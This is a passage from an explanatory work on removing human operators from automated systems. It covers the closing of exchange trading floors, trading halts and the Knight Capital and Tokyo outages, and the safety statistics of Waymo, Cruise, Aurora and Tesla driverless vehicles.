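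Chicago's futures pits, the stepped rings where traders shouted and signalled to one another, disappeared more slowly. *Who Paid the Price when the Livestock Futures Pits Closed?* (2024) describes how the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) announced in February 2015 that it would end almost all floor trading, and closed the pits that July. Most pits had been losing volume for years, though the livestock and US Treasury pits still handled a sizeable share of trading. CME closed the pits mainly to save money, because a pit needs space, clerks and officials however few people trade in it.

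A few pits, mostly for options, stayed open until the pandemic closed them in March 2020. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell at a set price, and traders often combine several in one order, which makes the order hard to match automatically. CME's floors were then handling about 10 percent of its business, according to the Reuters article *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (McCrank, 2020). The company said that the closure had little effect on trading. The closure was in effect a trial that CME would probably never have chosen to run. In May 2021 it announced that it would keep only the pit for options on short-term interest rates and leave the others closed.

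### Why New York kept its floor

New York faced the same competition, and in April 2005 the NYSE announced a merger with Archipelago, an electronic exchange. Knowledge at Wharton quoted the economist Jeremy Siegel, who thought the success of electronic markets had probably made such a move inevitable, though recent scandals at the exchange might have hastened it. The NYSE then built what it called a hybrid market, with an electronic book running alongside the floor. Polimenis (2020) notes in *Trading on the Floor after Sweeping the Book* that specialists and brokers were sceptical because direct electronic access to the orders would compete with them inside their own exchange.

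Between about 2005 and 2009, the NYSE's share of US stock trades fell from more than three-quarters to a third, and the number of people on its floor halved over a decade to about 1,500, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010). Goldman Sachs paid $5.4 billion for a leading specialist firm in 2000. In 2014 it was offering the floor business for $30 million, the Los Angeles Times (2014) reported. Intercontinental Exchange, which had just taken over the NYSE, had promised to keep the floor open. The common view on Wall Street was that it did so mainly for publicity.

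The floor survived partly for publicity, but also because its people still had work at the beginning and end of the day. Floor brokers handled only around 5 percent of trading during the day but 33 percent of the opening and closing auctions, according to *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means* by SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade association. Specialists had become designated market makers, who still have a duty to keep trading orderly in their stocks but do most of their dealing by algorithm.

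The closing auction is the more important of the two. At 4 p.m. the exchange finds the single price at which the most shares can change hands and trades them all at that price. Index funds need this price because investors and regulators value the funds by it. *Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) explains how the rules then in force favoured the floor.

1. Until 3:50 p.m. anyone could enter an ordinary order for the auction. After that, nobody could change or cancel one except to correct a genuine error.
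2. Floor brokers could go on entering, changing and cancelling a special type, the D-Order, until ten seconds before the close.
3. The exchange published a running forecast of the closing price from 3:45, but left D-Orders out of it until 3:55.

A client who wanted to wait for late news therefore had to go through a floor broker and pay a higher fee. Hu and Murphy estimate that D-Orders brought the exchange between $52 million and $101 million in fees in 2018, which gave it a reason to keep the floor that had little to do with human judgment.

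### The floor closure of 2020

The NYSE closed its floor on 23 March 2020, after two people at the exchange tested positive for COVID-19. It had never closed the floor while keeping its electronic market open. Market makers carried on remotely, but floor brokers could not trade, and D-Orders disappeared from the auctions.

In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) used a difference-in-differences design to compare NYSE stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, an all-electronic exchange that the floor closure did not affect. If trading costs rose from 6 to 11 units for NYSE stocks and from 6 to 10 for the matched Nasdaq stocks (invented figures), the pandemic would explain 4 units of the NYSE increase and the closure the remaining 1.

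They measured effective spreads and pricing errors. The effective spread is twice the gap between the price a trader pays and the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. In the order book above, the midpoint before F arrived was $20.015, so F's average price gave an effective spread of about 1.3 cents. A pricing error is the part of a price movement that is only temporary noise. Effective spreads and pricing errors both rose for NYSE stocks relative to the controls, and pricing errors grew by 2 to 6 percent, according to University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). In the working paper, which Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* quotes, the effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions, when the work is least routine.

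The floor reopened in stages, which helped the economists study what people on the floor had contributed. About 80 brokers, a quarter of the usual number, came back on 26 May, according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020). Some market makers followed on 17 June and could run auctions by hand again but could not yet accept spoken bids and offers, according to Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020). Brogaard and colleagues compare two partial reopenings and conclude that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch adds that clients can give a broker some freedom to act for them.

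The exchange's own study, published in April 2020, reached a similar conclusion, finding that spreads widened after the closure and that fewer orders were available to trade against in the last half hour. But it compared the weeks from 20 February to 20 March with those from 23 March to 15 April. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) points out that the earlier period contained a historic crash and the later one a rebound. Without a control group, the study cannot show how much of the change came from closing the floor. The NYSE also had a commercial interest in the result because it sells the service it was evaluating.

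Hu and Murphy looked only at the close and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared forecast and actual closing prices for S&P 500 companies between 2011 and 2018. Just before 3:55 p.m., the forecast was off by more than 105 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on the NYSE and by about 10 on Nasdaq. In one auction out of six, adding D-Orders to the published figures changed a surplus of buyers into a surplus of sellers or the reverse. The closing price was also less reliable on the NYSE, where the next morning's opening reversed 66% of the auction's price move, compared with 27% on Nasdaq.

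When the floor closed, the share of final volume that the exchange had matched by 3:55 rose from 56 to 84 percent, and the forecast error fell by more than 100 basis points relative to Nasdaq. Both changes reversed when the brokers returned. This is strong evidence that the brokers' orders caused the uncertainty, but weaker evidence that the auctions were better without them, because a forecast is bound to improve once nobody can change an order after 3:50, and people can agree early on a wrong price.

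Some of Hu and Murphy's results point the other way. During the closure, the gap between the last ordinary trade and the closing price grew by 4 basis points on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq, and only about half of the increase disappeared after the reopening. They suggest that the increase reflected real news, since many NYSE companies had broken supply chains and Nasdaq's technology firms did not. In the 2020 draft of *Vestigial Tails?*, the closure had no statistically significant effect on overnight reversals. In the abstract of the version accepted by *Management Science*, they write more firmly that evidence from the closure supports a causal link between late floor orders and poor closing prices. Nasdaq's own researchers, who had an incentive to play down the value of their rival's floor, reported that Nasdaq's advantage at the close grew by over 3 basis points in the week the floor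 shut, according to Markets Media's *Are designated market makers really better in stressed markets*. That suggests the NYSE's auctions worked worse with the floor empty.

The point about supply chains also weakens the study by Brogaard and colleagues, which used Nasdaq stocks as controls. Matching similar stocks reduces the problem but may not remove it, since the closure began in the worst month of the crisis. The two partial reopenings are better evidence, because an outside cause would have had to change on the same dates. Hu and Murphy suggest that the floor's privileges at the close may partly subsidise the market-making firms, which must post narrow spreads for the rest of the day. In that case both papers could be right, and investors trading at the close would be paying for better prices at other times.

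Neither paper can separate the effect of the people on the floor from the effect of their privileges, because the closure removed both. When the floor reopened on 26 May, a quarter of the brokers, with no market makers, handled 19.1 percent of the closing auction, more than half of the floor's usual 32.9 percent. The next day their share was 30 percent, NYSE (2020) reported. So few brokers could hardly have won the business back in two days if clients had mainly wanted a broker's attention. Clients probably wanted the right to cancel or change their orders late, which a computer can provide. Euronext lets everyone do this electronically in the closing auction, according to *Effects of MiFID II on stock price formation* (2020), while the NYSE allowed it only through floor brokers.

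Whoever is right, the amounts are small, and the floor turned out to be unnecessary as a fallback. McCrank reported that none of the American exchanges that had closed their floors had a major technical failure during two months that included some of the most volatile trading on record. The NYSE lost about 2.5 percentage points of market share between the first and second quarters, by SIFMA's count.

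### The floors in 2026

The NYSE's floor has since handled a growing share of the closing auction, the largest trading event of the day. NYSE (2026) says that orders sent through floor brokers now make up more than half of the auction. It also says that the floor is the last one in US equities and runs on the same platform as the electronic book. The brokers handle these orders mostly by computer. Their number fell from about 2,000 to a few hundred in the few decades before the pandemic.

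The NYSE's owner also announced in January 2026 that it was developing a platform for trading digital tokens that mirror listed shares around the clock. The plan still needed the regulator's approval. Sam Burns, a strategist interviewed for The Straits Times' *‘Instant settlement’: Wall Street intends to stay open around the clock*, said people could not have kept up with non-stop trading when they had to shout and write everything down. A market that never closed would leave little work for a floor that specialises in the opening and the close.

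The busiest remaining trading floor in Chicago is the options floor of Cboe Global Markets. It closed on 13 March 2020 and reopened on 15 June, after customers had struggled to complete the riskiest and most complex orders electronically, according to Global Trading. Ed Tilly, Cboe's chief executive at the time, told analysts that customers would decide when the floor was no longer useful. It was still open in December 2026, when Cboe added a visitor centre for its bell-ringing ceremony, according to Traders Magazine's *Cboe Enhances Trading Floor Visitor Experience* (2026). CME probably still runs the only pit it kept open in 2021.

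The London Metal Exchange (LME) has the Ring, a circle of red seats where dealers trade each metal by open outcry in sessions of a few minutes. It closed in March 2020 and reopened in September 2021, but it now supplies only the midday official prices, and closing prices come from electronic trading. The Ring still appears to be in use in 2026, but the LME is steering business toward electronic trading. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *LME cuts electronic trading fees but raises inter-office charges for 2027* that from January 2027 the exchange will cut its electronic fees and raise most charges for deals made directly between firms by almost 20 percent.

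### Trading halts, price bands and cancelled trades

On a trading floor, a specialist facing a flood of sell orders could stop trading in the stock, look for buyers and reopen at a lower price. On 6 May 2010, no equivalent safeguard covered all the electronic markets. At about 2:30 that afternoon, an investment company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Within minutes the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, about 9 percent on the day. It regained most of the loss within roughly twenty minutes.

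CME's system stopped the fall in the futures by automatically pausing trading in the contract for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return, and the price began to recover. Individual stocks had no such pause across all exchanges. Many firms withdrew their orders, and sellers found only placeholder bids that dealers had never expected anyone to accept, some at one cent a share. The NYSE had its own rules for slowing trading and handing it to the floor, but by then it handled only about a third of trades. Orders went to other exchanges instead, so the NYSE's human fallback could not protect stocks that traded in a dozen marketplaces.

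That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 p.m. If a share had been trading at $40, a sale at $15 was cancelled but a sale at $17 stood. Regulators then replaced this improvised remedy with rules that apply across all exchanges at once. *Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets* (2019) describes two kinds of these rules.

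- Price bands for single stocks. Trades may not take place too far from the recent average price. If the average is $40 and the band is 5 percent, the limits are $38 and $42. If the price stays stuck at a limit for fifteen seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes on every exchange.
- Market-wide circuit breakers. Trading in all stocks stops for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent it stops for the day. If the index had closed at 6,000, the thresholds would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

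The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, each time before the NYSE closed its floor. European exchanges use similar safeguards. On Euronext, an order that would push the price outside a permitted range may trade only in part, or may halt trading until a new auction sets a price.

People still help restart trading after some halts. The NYSE's market makers can run the reopening auction by hand, and NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) claims that reopening prices were closer to later trading prices once the market makers had returned from remote work in January 2021. But volume and volatility rose at the same time, and the exchange offers no comparison with a market that had no such change. People also decide which trades to cancel. In March 2022 the LME cancelled a morning's nickel trades after the price had more than doubled in hours to over $100,000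 a tonne. The firms that stood to profit were furious, but the High Court upheld the decision, and Home's *Resurgent London Metal Exchange rides speculative tsunami* finds that most funds seem to have forgiven the exchange.

#### Knight Capital and Tokyo

Price bands protect a market from bad prices, but they do little for a firm whose own program malfunctions. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest American trading firms, started using new software that its staff had installed on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had an abandoned function, which the new system's orders accidentally switched on. The function kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made some four million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million, which nearly destroyed the firm.

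Knight's engineers were working on the problem the whole time. Before finding the cause, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which then began to malfunction like the eighth. Such errors count toward *e* in the break-even test, and this one fits Bainbridge's warning about operators who must act at once on little information. Knight's safe state was to be disconnected from the exchanges, and cutting the connection could have stopped its losses within seconds, but it had no procedure for doing so automatically. Exchanges cancelled trades in only a few of the stocks, and Knight had to bear the losses on the rest.

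The Tokyo Stock Exchange closed its trading floor in 1999. On 1 October 2020, a memory fault disabled one of two storage devices that its trading system depended on. The second should have taken over automatically, but an incorrect setting prevented the switch, much as AT&T's backup processors had failed to help in 1990. Engineers could have restarted the system during the day, but that would have deleted orders brokers had already sent, and many firms were not ready to start again without them. After consulting the firms, the exchange stayed closed all day and reopened the next morning. Smaller Japanese exchanges that used the same system also had to stop trading.

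After 21 years of electronic trading, Tokyo's brokers had no floor to go back to, and nobody could have staffed one at an hour's notice. They did not need a floor to avoid disaster, because a stock market, like a train, can stop and start again, and the shares still belong to the same people the next day. But a halt does much more harm than is apparent from outside. Owners cannot sell, companies cannot insure themselves against price changes, and funds lose the prices they use to value their holdings. Traders who expect a halt may also sell sooner to get out before it.

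The LME faced part of that drawback on 16 March 2026, when its electronic trading froze at 2:44 p.m., just before the period in which it calculates closing prices, according to Liguid, in *LME Outage Shakes Metals Markets in Volatile Times*. The war in the Middle East had already unsettled the metals market, and dealers could not hedge at official prices. They could still trade directly between offices, but the LME used a reserve formula, not people, to replace the missing prices. It restarted electronic trading in the early evening on a second system.

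## Driverless taxis and trucks: removing the person on an open road

A driverless taxi that stops in the street can block the cars behind it, whereas a stopped metro train has the track to itself and a stock exchange that freezes can reopen the next morning. A metro's safety software follows rules that people wrote, but a driverless car relies heavily on software that learned from examples, and it drives on streets that its makers do not control. Companies have nonetheless begun to remove the driver, though the change is not yet complete.

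Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is by far the largest operator. It has about 4,000 cars in more than ten American cities and sells over 500,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). September 2026 was its busiest month yet in California, with 1,528,823 driverless rides (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

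### From safety driver to empty car

Companies usually remove the person in stages.

1. A safety driver sits behind the wheel while the software drives, and takes over if it makes a mistake.
2. An observer rides along, sometimes in another seat. The observer may be able to stop the vehicle but is not expected to drive it.
3. The vehicle runs with no staff on board, and people at a distance answer its questions.

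A Level 4 vehicle, on the scale published by the standards body SAE International, does all the driving without a human driver, but only within its operating domain, such as certain streets in certain weather.

Safety drivers have the same trouble staying alert as Bainbridge's plant operators. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone streaming a television show. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) lists this as one of two crashes that were enough to shut down a company's Level 4 programme. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

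Waymo reached the last stage one city at a time. Its driverless miles in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, and it added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In May 2026 it pulled back and stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites, according to the Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo could limit where its cars drive instead of putting drivers back, as Yokohama's metro operator had to do when it had a problem, because a taxi can usually take another road.

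### What remote staff can and cannot do

When a Waymo car has trouble interpreting a situation, it can contact a human agent for more information, such as whether a street is closed. The car continues to drive itself, and Waymo calls this remote assistance. In remote operation, a person steers the vehicle from a distance. Teoh and colleagues point out that the federal crash data do not distinguish the two.

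Remote assistance works for questions that can wait, but it is of little use in an emergency. If an agent needs five seconds to look at the video and understand the scene, a car going 30 mph travels about 67 metres in that time. So the software has to handle anything sudden on its own, as Bainbridge advised for processes that fail within seconds.

Other parts of the driver's job now fall to support staff, who talk to passengers, and field crews, who collect cars that cannot move. A passenger who leaves a door open can strand a car until somebody closes it, much as an open landing door put Mailloux's elevator out of service in 1895.

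Remote staff can save money because one agent can serve many cars. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of General Motors' driverless taxi company Cruise, said in 2023 that its cars needed remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. At 3 percent, one agent could in principle serve about 33 cars. In practice a company needs more agents, because requests do not arrive evenly.

### How much driving proves a given rate

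A company that wants to remove the driver has to show that its cars crash rarely enough. Suppose a car has a chance F of crashing in any one mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a crash is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for small F is very close to e^(−Fn). If Fn is 3, that chance is about 5 percent. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a crash, its true crash rate is, with 95 percent confidence, no higher than 3/n per mile. A fleet that has driven 3 million miles without a crash probably crashes no more than once per million miles, but that record is not enough to show that its rate is much lower.

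*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this to deaths on American roads. Human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it does at least as well. The table applies the same formula to less serious outcomes. The rates in the first two rows come from Teoh and colleagues, and the rate for serious injuries comes from Waymo. All three cover city streets but not freeways.

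| Outcome | Rate for human drivers | Miles without a failure needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reported to the police | 4.06 per million miles | 740,000 |
| Crash with an injury | 1.49 per million miles | 2 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

A company can therefore learn fairly soon whether its cars crash less often than human drivers do, but it will have removed the drivers from hundreds or thousands of cars before it knows whether the cars kill people less often.

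A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would have taken about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in March 2026, it takes about 16 months. But the formula assumes no failures and gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive to estimate its death rate to within 20 percent. The uncertainty in a count of x deaths is roughly 1.96/√x as a share of the count, so the estimate requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo would need about 42 years to drive that far at its March pace.

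These targets are less strict than those for railways. At 25 mph, human driving results in one death per 3.7 million hours. The strictest railway standard allows a safety function one dangerous failure per billion hours. To show that by testing, a single machine would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure, and 4,000 cars running nonstop would need 86 years.

#### Why more testing does not solve the problem

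Butler and Finelli examined ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example is a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, so testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years, on average, to produce the first failure.

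Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement can take far too long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs that other researchers had tested and repaired. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, it would meet the flight-control target after 23 repairs, but rare bugs take a long time to appear, and waiting for the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

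Another answer is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority result. This works only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can confirm this by experiment at such low failure rates, because the experiment would also take too long. The duplicate processors that failed together at AT&T in 1990 ran identical software, but versions written by different teams may also share mistakes, for instance where the problem itself is hard.

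Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result in 1993 with a different method. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and it then runs for a thousand hours without failing, the chance that it will survive the next thousand hours is only about a half. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified.

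Metro engineers could supplement testing with mathematical proof because they could state in symbols that no two trains may occupy the same block, but nobody has written an equivalent definition of a pedestrian. Driverless car companies rely instead on a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable, supported by simulations, track tests and road tests. For example, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence that the cars can avoid the kinds of crash that kill people today, but a simulation of past human crashes cannot include the mistakes that only a machine would make.

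An update can also introduce a new flaw, as one did at AT&T in 1990. Waymo's figures combine all its versions, because splitting the miles between them would leave too few to judge each one. The older miles are good evidence about today's cars only if no later change made anything worse.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts its crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and compares them with police records of human crashes on the same kinds of road in the same areas, excluding freeways. Since some districts are more dangerous than others, it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human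 figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of these crashes are not reported to the police.

| Outcome, regardless of fault | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row rests on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

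Waymo has an interest in these results, although it publishes the data and its methods have passed peer review. The IIHS study is a useful check because it used a different method. The researchers removed duplicates from the federal reports for July 2021 to December 2024, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Many of these were trivial, since companies had to report almost any contact. Three researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had been an ordinary one without expensive sensors. They kept doubtful cases in, which raises Waymo's count.

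That left Waymo with 64 crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. This is a 68 percent reduction (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). Injury and fatal crashes were 81 percent less frequent. The results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 3 percent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little. The study is a preprint, its judgements are subjective, and the mileage figures still come from Waymo.

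#### The choice of benchmark

The two studies give quite different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. In Phoenix the figures are 1.95 and 1.33. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes can explain the gap in Phoenix, because 1.33 divided by 0.68 is 1.96, but the same correction raises the San Francisco figure only to 1.87. The rest of that gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area around the city, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its taxis operate.

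Waymo's weighting makes sense because the relevant comparison is with people driving the same streets, but the result depends heavily on it. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 82 percent below the weighted human rate and still 55 percent below the IIHS rate for human drivers. The IIHS comparison is unfairly harsh on Waymo, because it counts minor Waymo injuries that nobody would have reported after an ordinary crash.

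Critics have raised several other objections.

- The average human includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept the average as a legitimate benchmark, since it is how people actually drive, but add that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe". A comparison with a sober, attentive driver would be more demanding, and nobody knows how many miles such people drive.
- The average human car is old. Infobae reports the view of some critics that the comparison mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly answers this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, only slightly less than the 92 percent it achieved against all cars.
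- Many Waymo cars are empty. Hubbard reports that nearly half the miles they drive in California carry no passenger, and a car with nobody in it has fewer people to injure. In the IIHS sample, 81 percent of crashes involving an empty Waymo caused only property damage, against 55 percent for occupied ones. Airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, though, and that measure shows the same 82 percent reduction.
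- The cars stick to easier roads. Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. The comparison excludes freeways for human drivers too, but no benchmark can show how the cars would do on roads they have never driven.

Injury crashes are so rare that a safety driver is hard to justify on cost. A fleet of 4,000 cars that drives 4 million miles a week averages 52,000 miles a year per car. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each car has one about every 29 years. If a safety driver cost $50,000 a year and prevented half of these crashes, which is a generous assumption, the average injury crash would have to cost about $2.9 million to justify the expense. A car that runs day and night would need several drivers, which raises the threshold further.

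#### What the record says about deaths

Waymo does not report a separate death rate because it says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumed no deaths.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's first 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and have a one in three chance of having none, so Waymo's record proved very little.

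There has since been at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in the Phoenix area, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. The reported facts suggest the Waymo was not at fault, but the method counts crashes regardless of fault, for both humans and machines. After one failure the 95 percent limit rises from 3/n to 4.74/n. If this was the only death in 271 million miles, the limit is 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is lower than the human rate of 2.2 on city streets and higher than the national rate of 1.09. A second death would raise it to 2.3, above both. The two human rates also count slightly different things, vehicles in fatal crashes and people killed, so one more fatal crash or a different benchmark could change the comparison. The large drop in serious injuries makes it likely that deaths have fallen too, but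 it doesn't show by how much.

Some people would say that waiting for this evidence leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than holding them back until they are nearly perfect. The argument depends on the cars being safer from the start, and a company cannot prove before release that they will cause fewer deaths. It also assumes that the public will keep accepting the cars after a bad crash.

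### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise lost its business over one crash. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible because it takes a damaged car out of traffic. Cruise's engineers had given the car a safe state, but the car injured the woman further by trying to reach it. A human driver might also have hit her, but would almost certainly have known that somebody was under the car. Remote staff could not have helped because everything was over within seconds. As at Yokohama, the designers had not automated something a driver does without thinking.

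California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. It considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, as Cruise had not been open about the dragging. Within days Cruise stopped all its driverless operations, and General Motors ended the taxi programme in December 2024. Waymo kept operating, and the public and regulators did not take the crash as evidence against driverless cars in general. Cruise could not recover by putting safety drivers back, because regulators no longer trusted the company.

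### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, some for long periods, and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires of human drivers. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the outage produced so many of these requests at once that the agents fell behind, leaving cars stopped in the road until they got an answer.

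A fleet can quickly run short of agents. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of 1,000 cars needs help 3 percent of the time. On an average day that keeps 30 agents busy, and a careful company might employ 50. If a power cut leaves 400 of the cars needing help 15 percent of the time, those cars need 60 agents and the other 600 still need 18. The company is then 28 agents short, and the cars waiting for help stand still and block the cars behind them.

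This is a common-cause failure like those that operators of elevator call centres worry about, except that people stuck in an elevator do not obstruct anybody else. Four hundred taxi drivers would each have dealt with the failed traffic lights themselves, but the remote staff could not keep up because a shared fallback is sized for faults that happen at different times. A company can hire more agents for the worst day, but it then loses part of the saving that made remote staff attractive. Waymo chose to reduce the demand for remote help. It said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed lights more decisively, which removes a human check in the situation it was kept for.

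#### Stopping as a safe state

The power cut also showed the limits of stopping on a public road. A stopped car is usually safer than a moving one for the people inside it, but it can delay an ambulance or a fire engine, and crash statistics do not include that harm.

Another vehicle may also hit a stopped driverless car. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 28 happened while the Waymo was stationary. Another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo in 13 crashes, while the Waymo rear-ended another vehicle in only two. Similarly, Waymo reports that its cars have 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes. This reduction is smaller partly because Waymo's software cannot make the driver behind pay attention. Some of the Waymos may also have stopped where a human driver would not have, but the data do not identify these cases.

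### Aurora's observer and Tesla's monitors

Stopping is even more dangerous for a heavy truck on a freeway, where other vehicles may approach at 70 mph. The truck has to reach the shoulder, and then somebody has to warn the traffic. US rules require the driver of a stopped truck to put out warning triangles within ten minutes. Aurora, which automates trucks, asked the federal trucking regulator to accept flashing lights on the cab instead. The regulator refused in 2024 but granted a temporary waiver in 2025.

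Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver at the end of April 2025. Within weeks it put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora said that its own safety analysis showed no need for a person there, and that the software would continue to do all the driving.

The automation had not failed, so the episode is little evidence of how well it drives. It shows that everyone who might be held responsible for an accident has to agree before the person can be removed, including a supplier whose name is on the truck. The observer gave PACCAR some reassurance but was not a full fallback, which is close to what Crootof and colleagues call the stand-in role. Waymo has less trouble of this kind because it has had years to settle such questions with its carmakers, while Tesla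 builds both the car and the software and so has no separate carmaker to ask.

Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car who watched the road and could stop the car. In January 2026 it began to offer some rides with no employee on board. Outsiders can say very little about how safe these rides are. Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo publish very little or no data on driverless mileage, and the 3/n bound cannot be calculated without the mileage, n.

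Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the monitoring job Tesla has eliminated. If one person watches each car on a screen, Tesla has moved the monitor from the passenger seat to an office, and its wage bill stays about the same. If one person watches twenty cars, requests for help can queue up, as they did for Waymo in San Francisco.

### The regulators in 2026

American regulators have mostly let companies decide when to remove the human driver. NHTSA does not approve driving software before it goes on the road. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes, which it can investigate, and it can press for a recall. In June 2025 it raised the reporting threshold so that companies would report fewer minor crashes.

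Federal crash reports are a weak basis for deciding whether to remove a human role. Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of descriptions by hand, nearly all with details blacked out, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. They want companies to report their mileage every month by location, and to state for each crash whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but thinks the federal data cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

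Individual crashes still draw closer scrutiny. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, opened an inquiry in 2026 after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases like this one, as well as traffic jams and small incidents.

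States and cities have more power over whether driverless vehicles can run. Texas, where Aurora and Tesla operate, passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to obtain state authorisation before they carry people or goods without a driver. Officials in some of the largest American cities remain reluctant to let Waymo in, citing disrupted traffic and the loss of driving jobs. The objection about jobs is an argument for employment protected by bargaining, so better crash figures will not resolve it.

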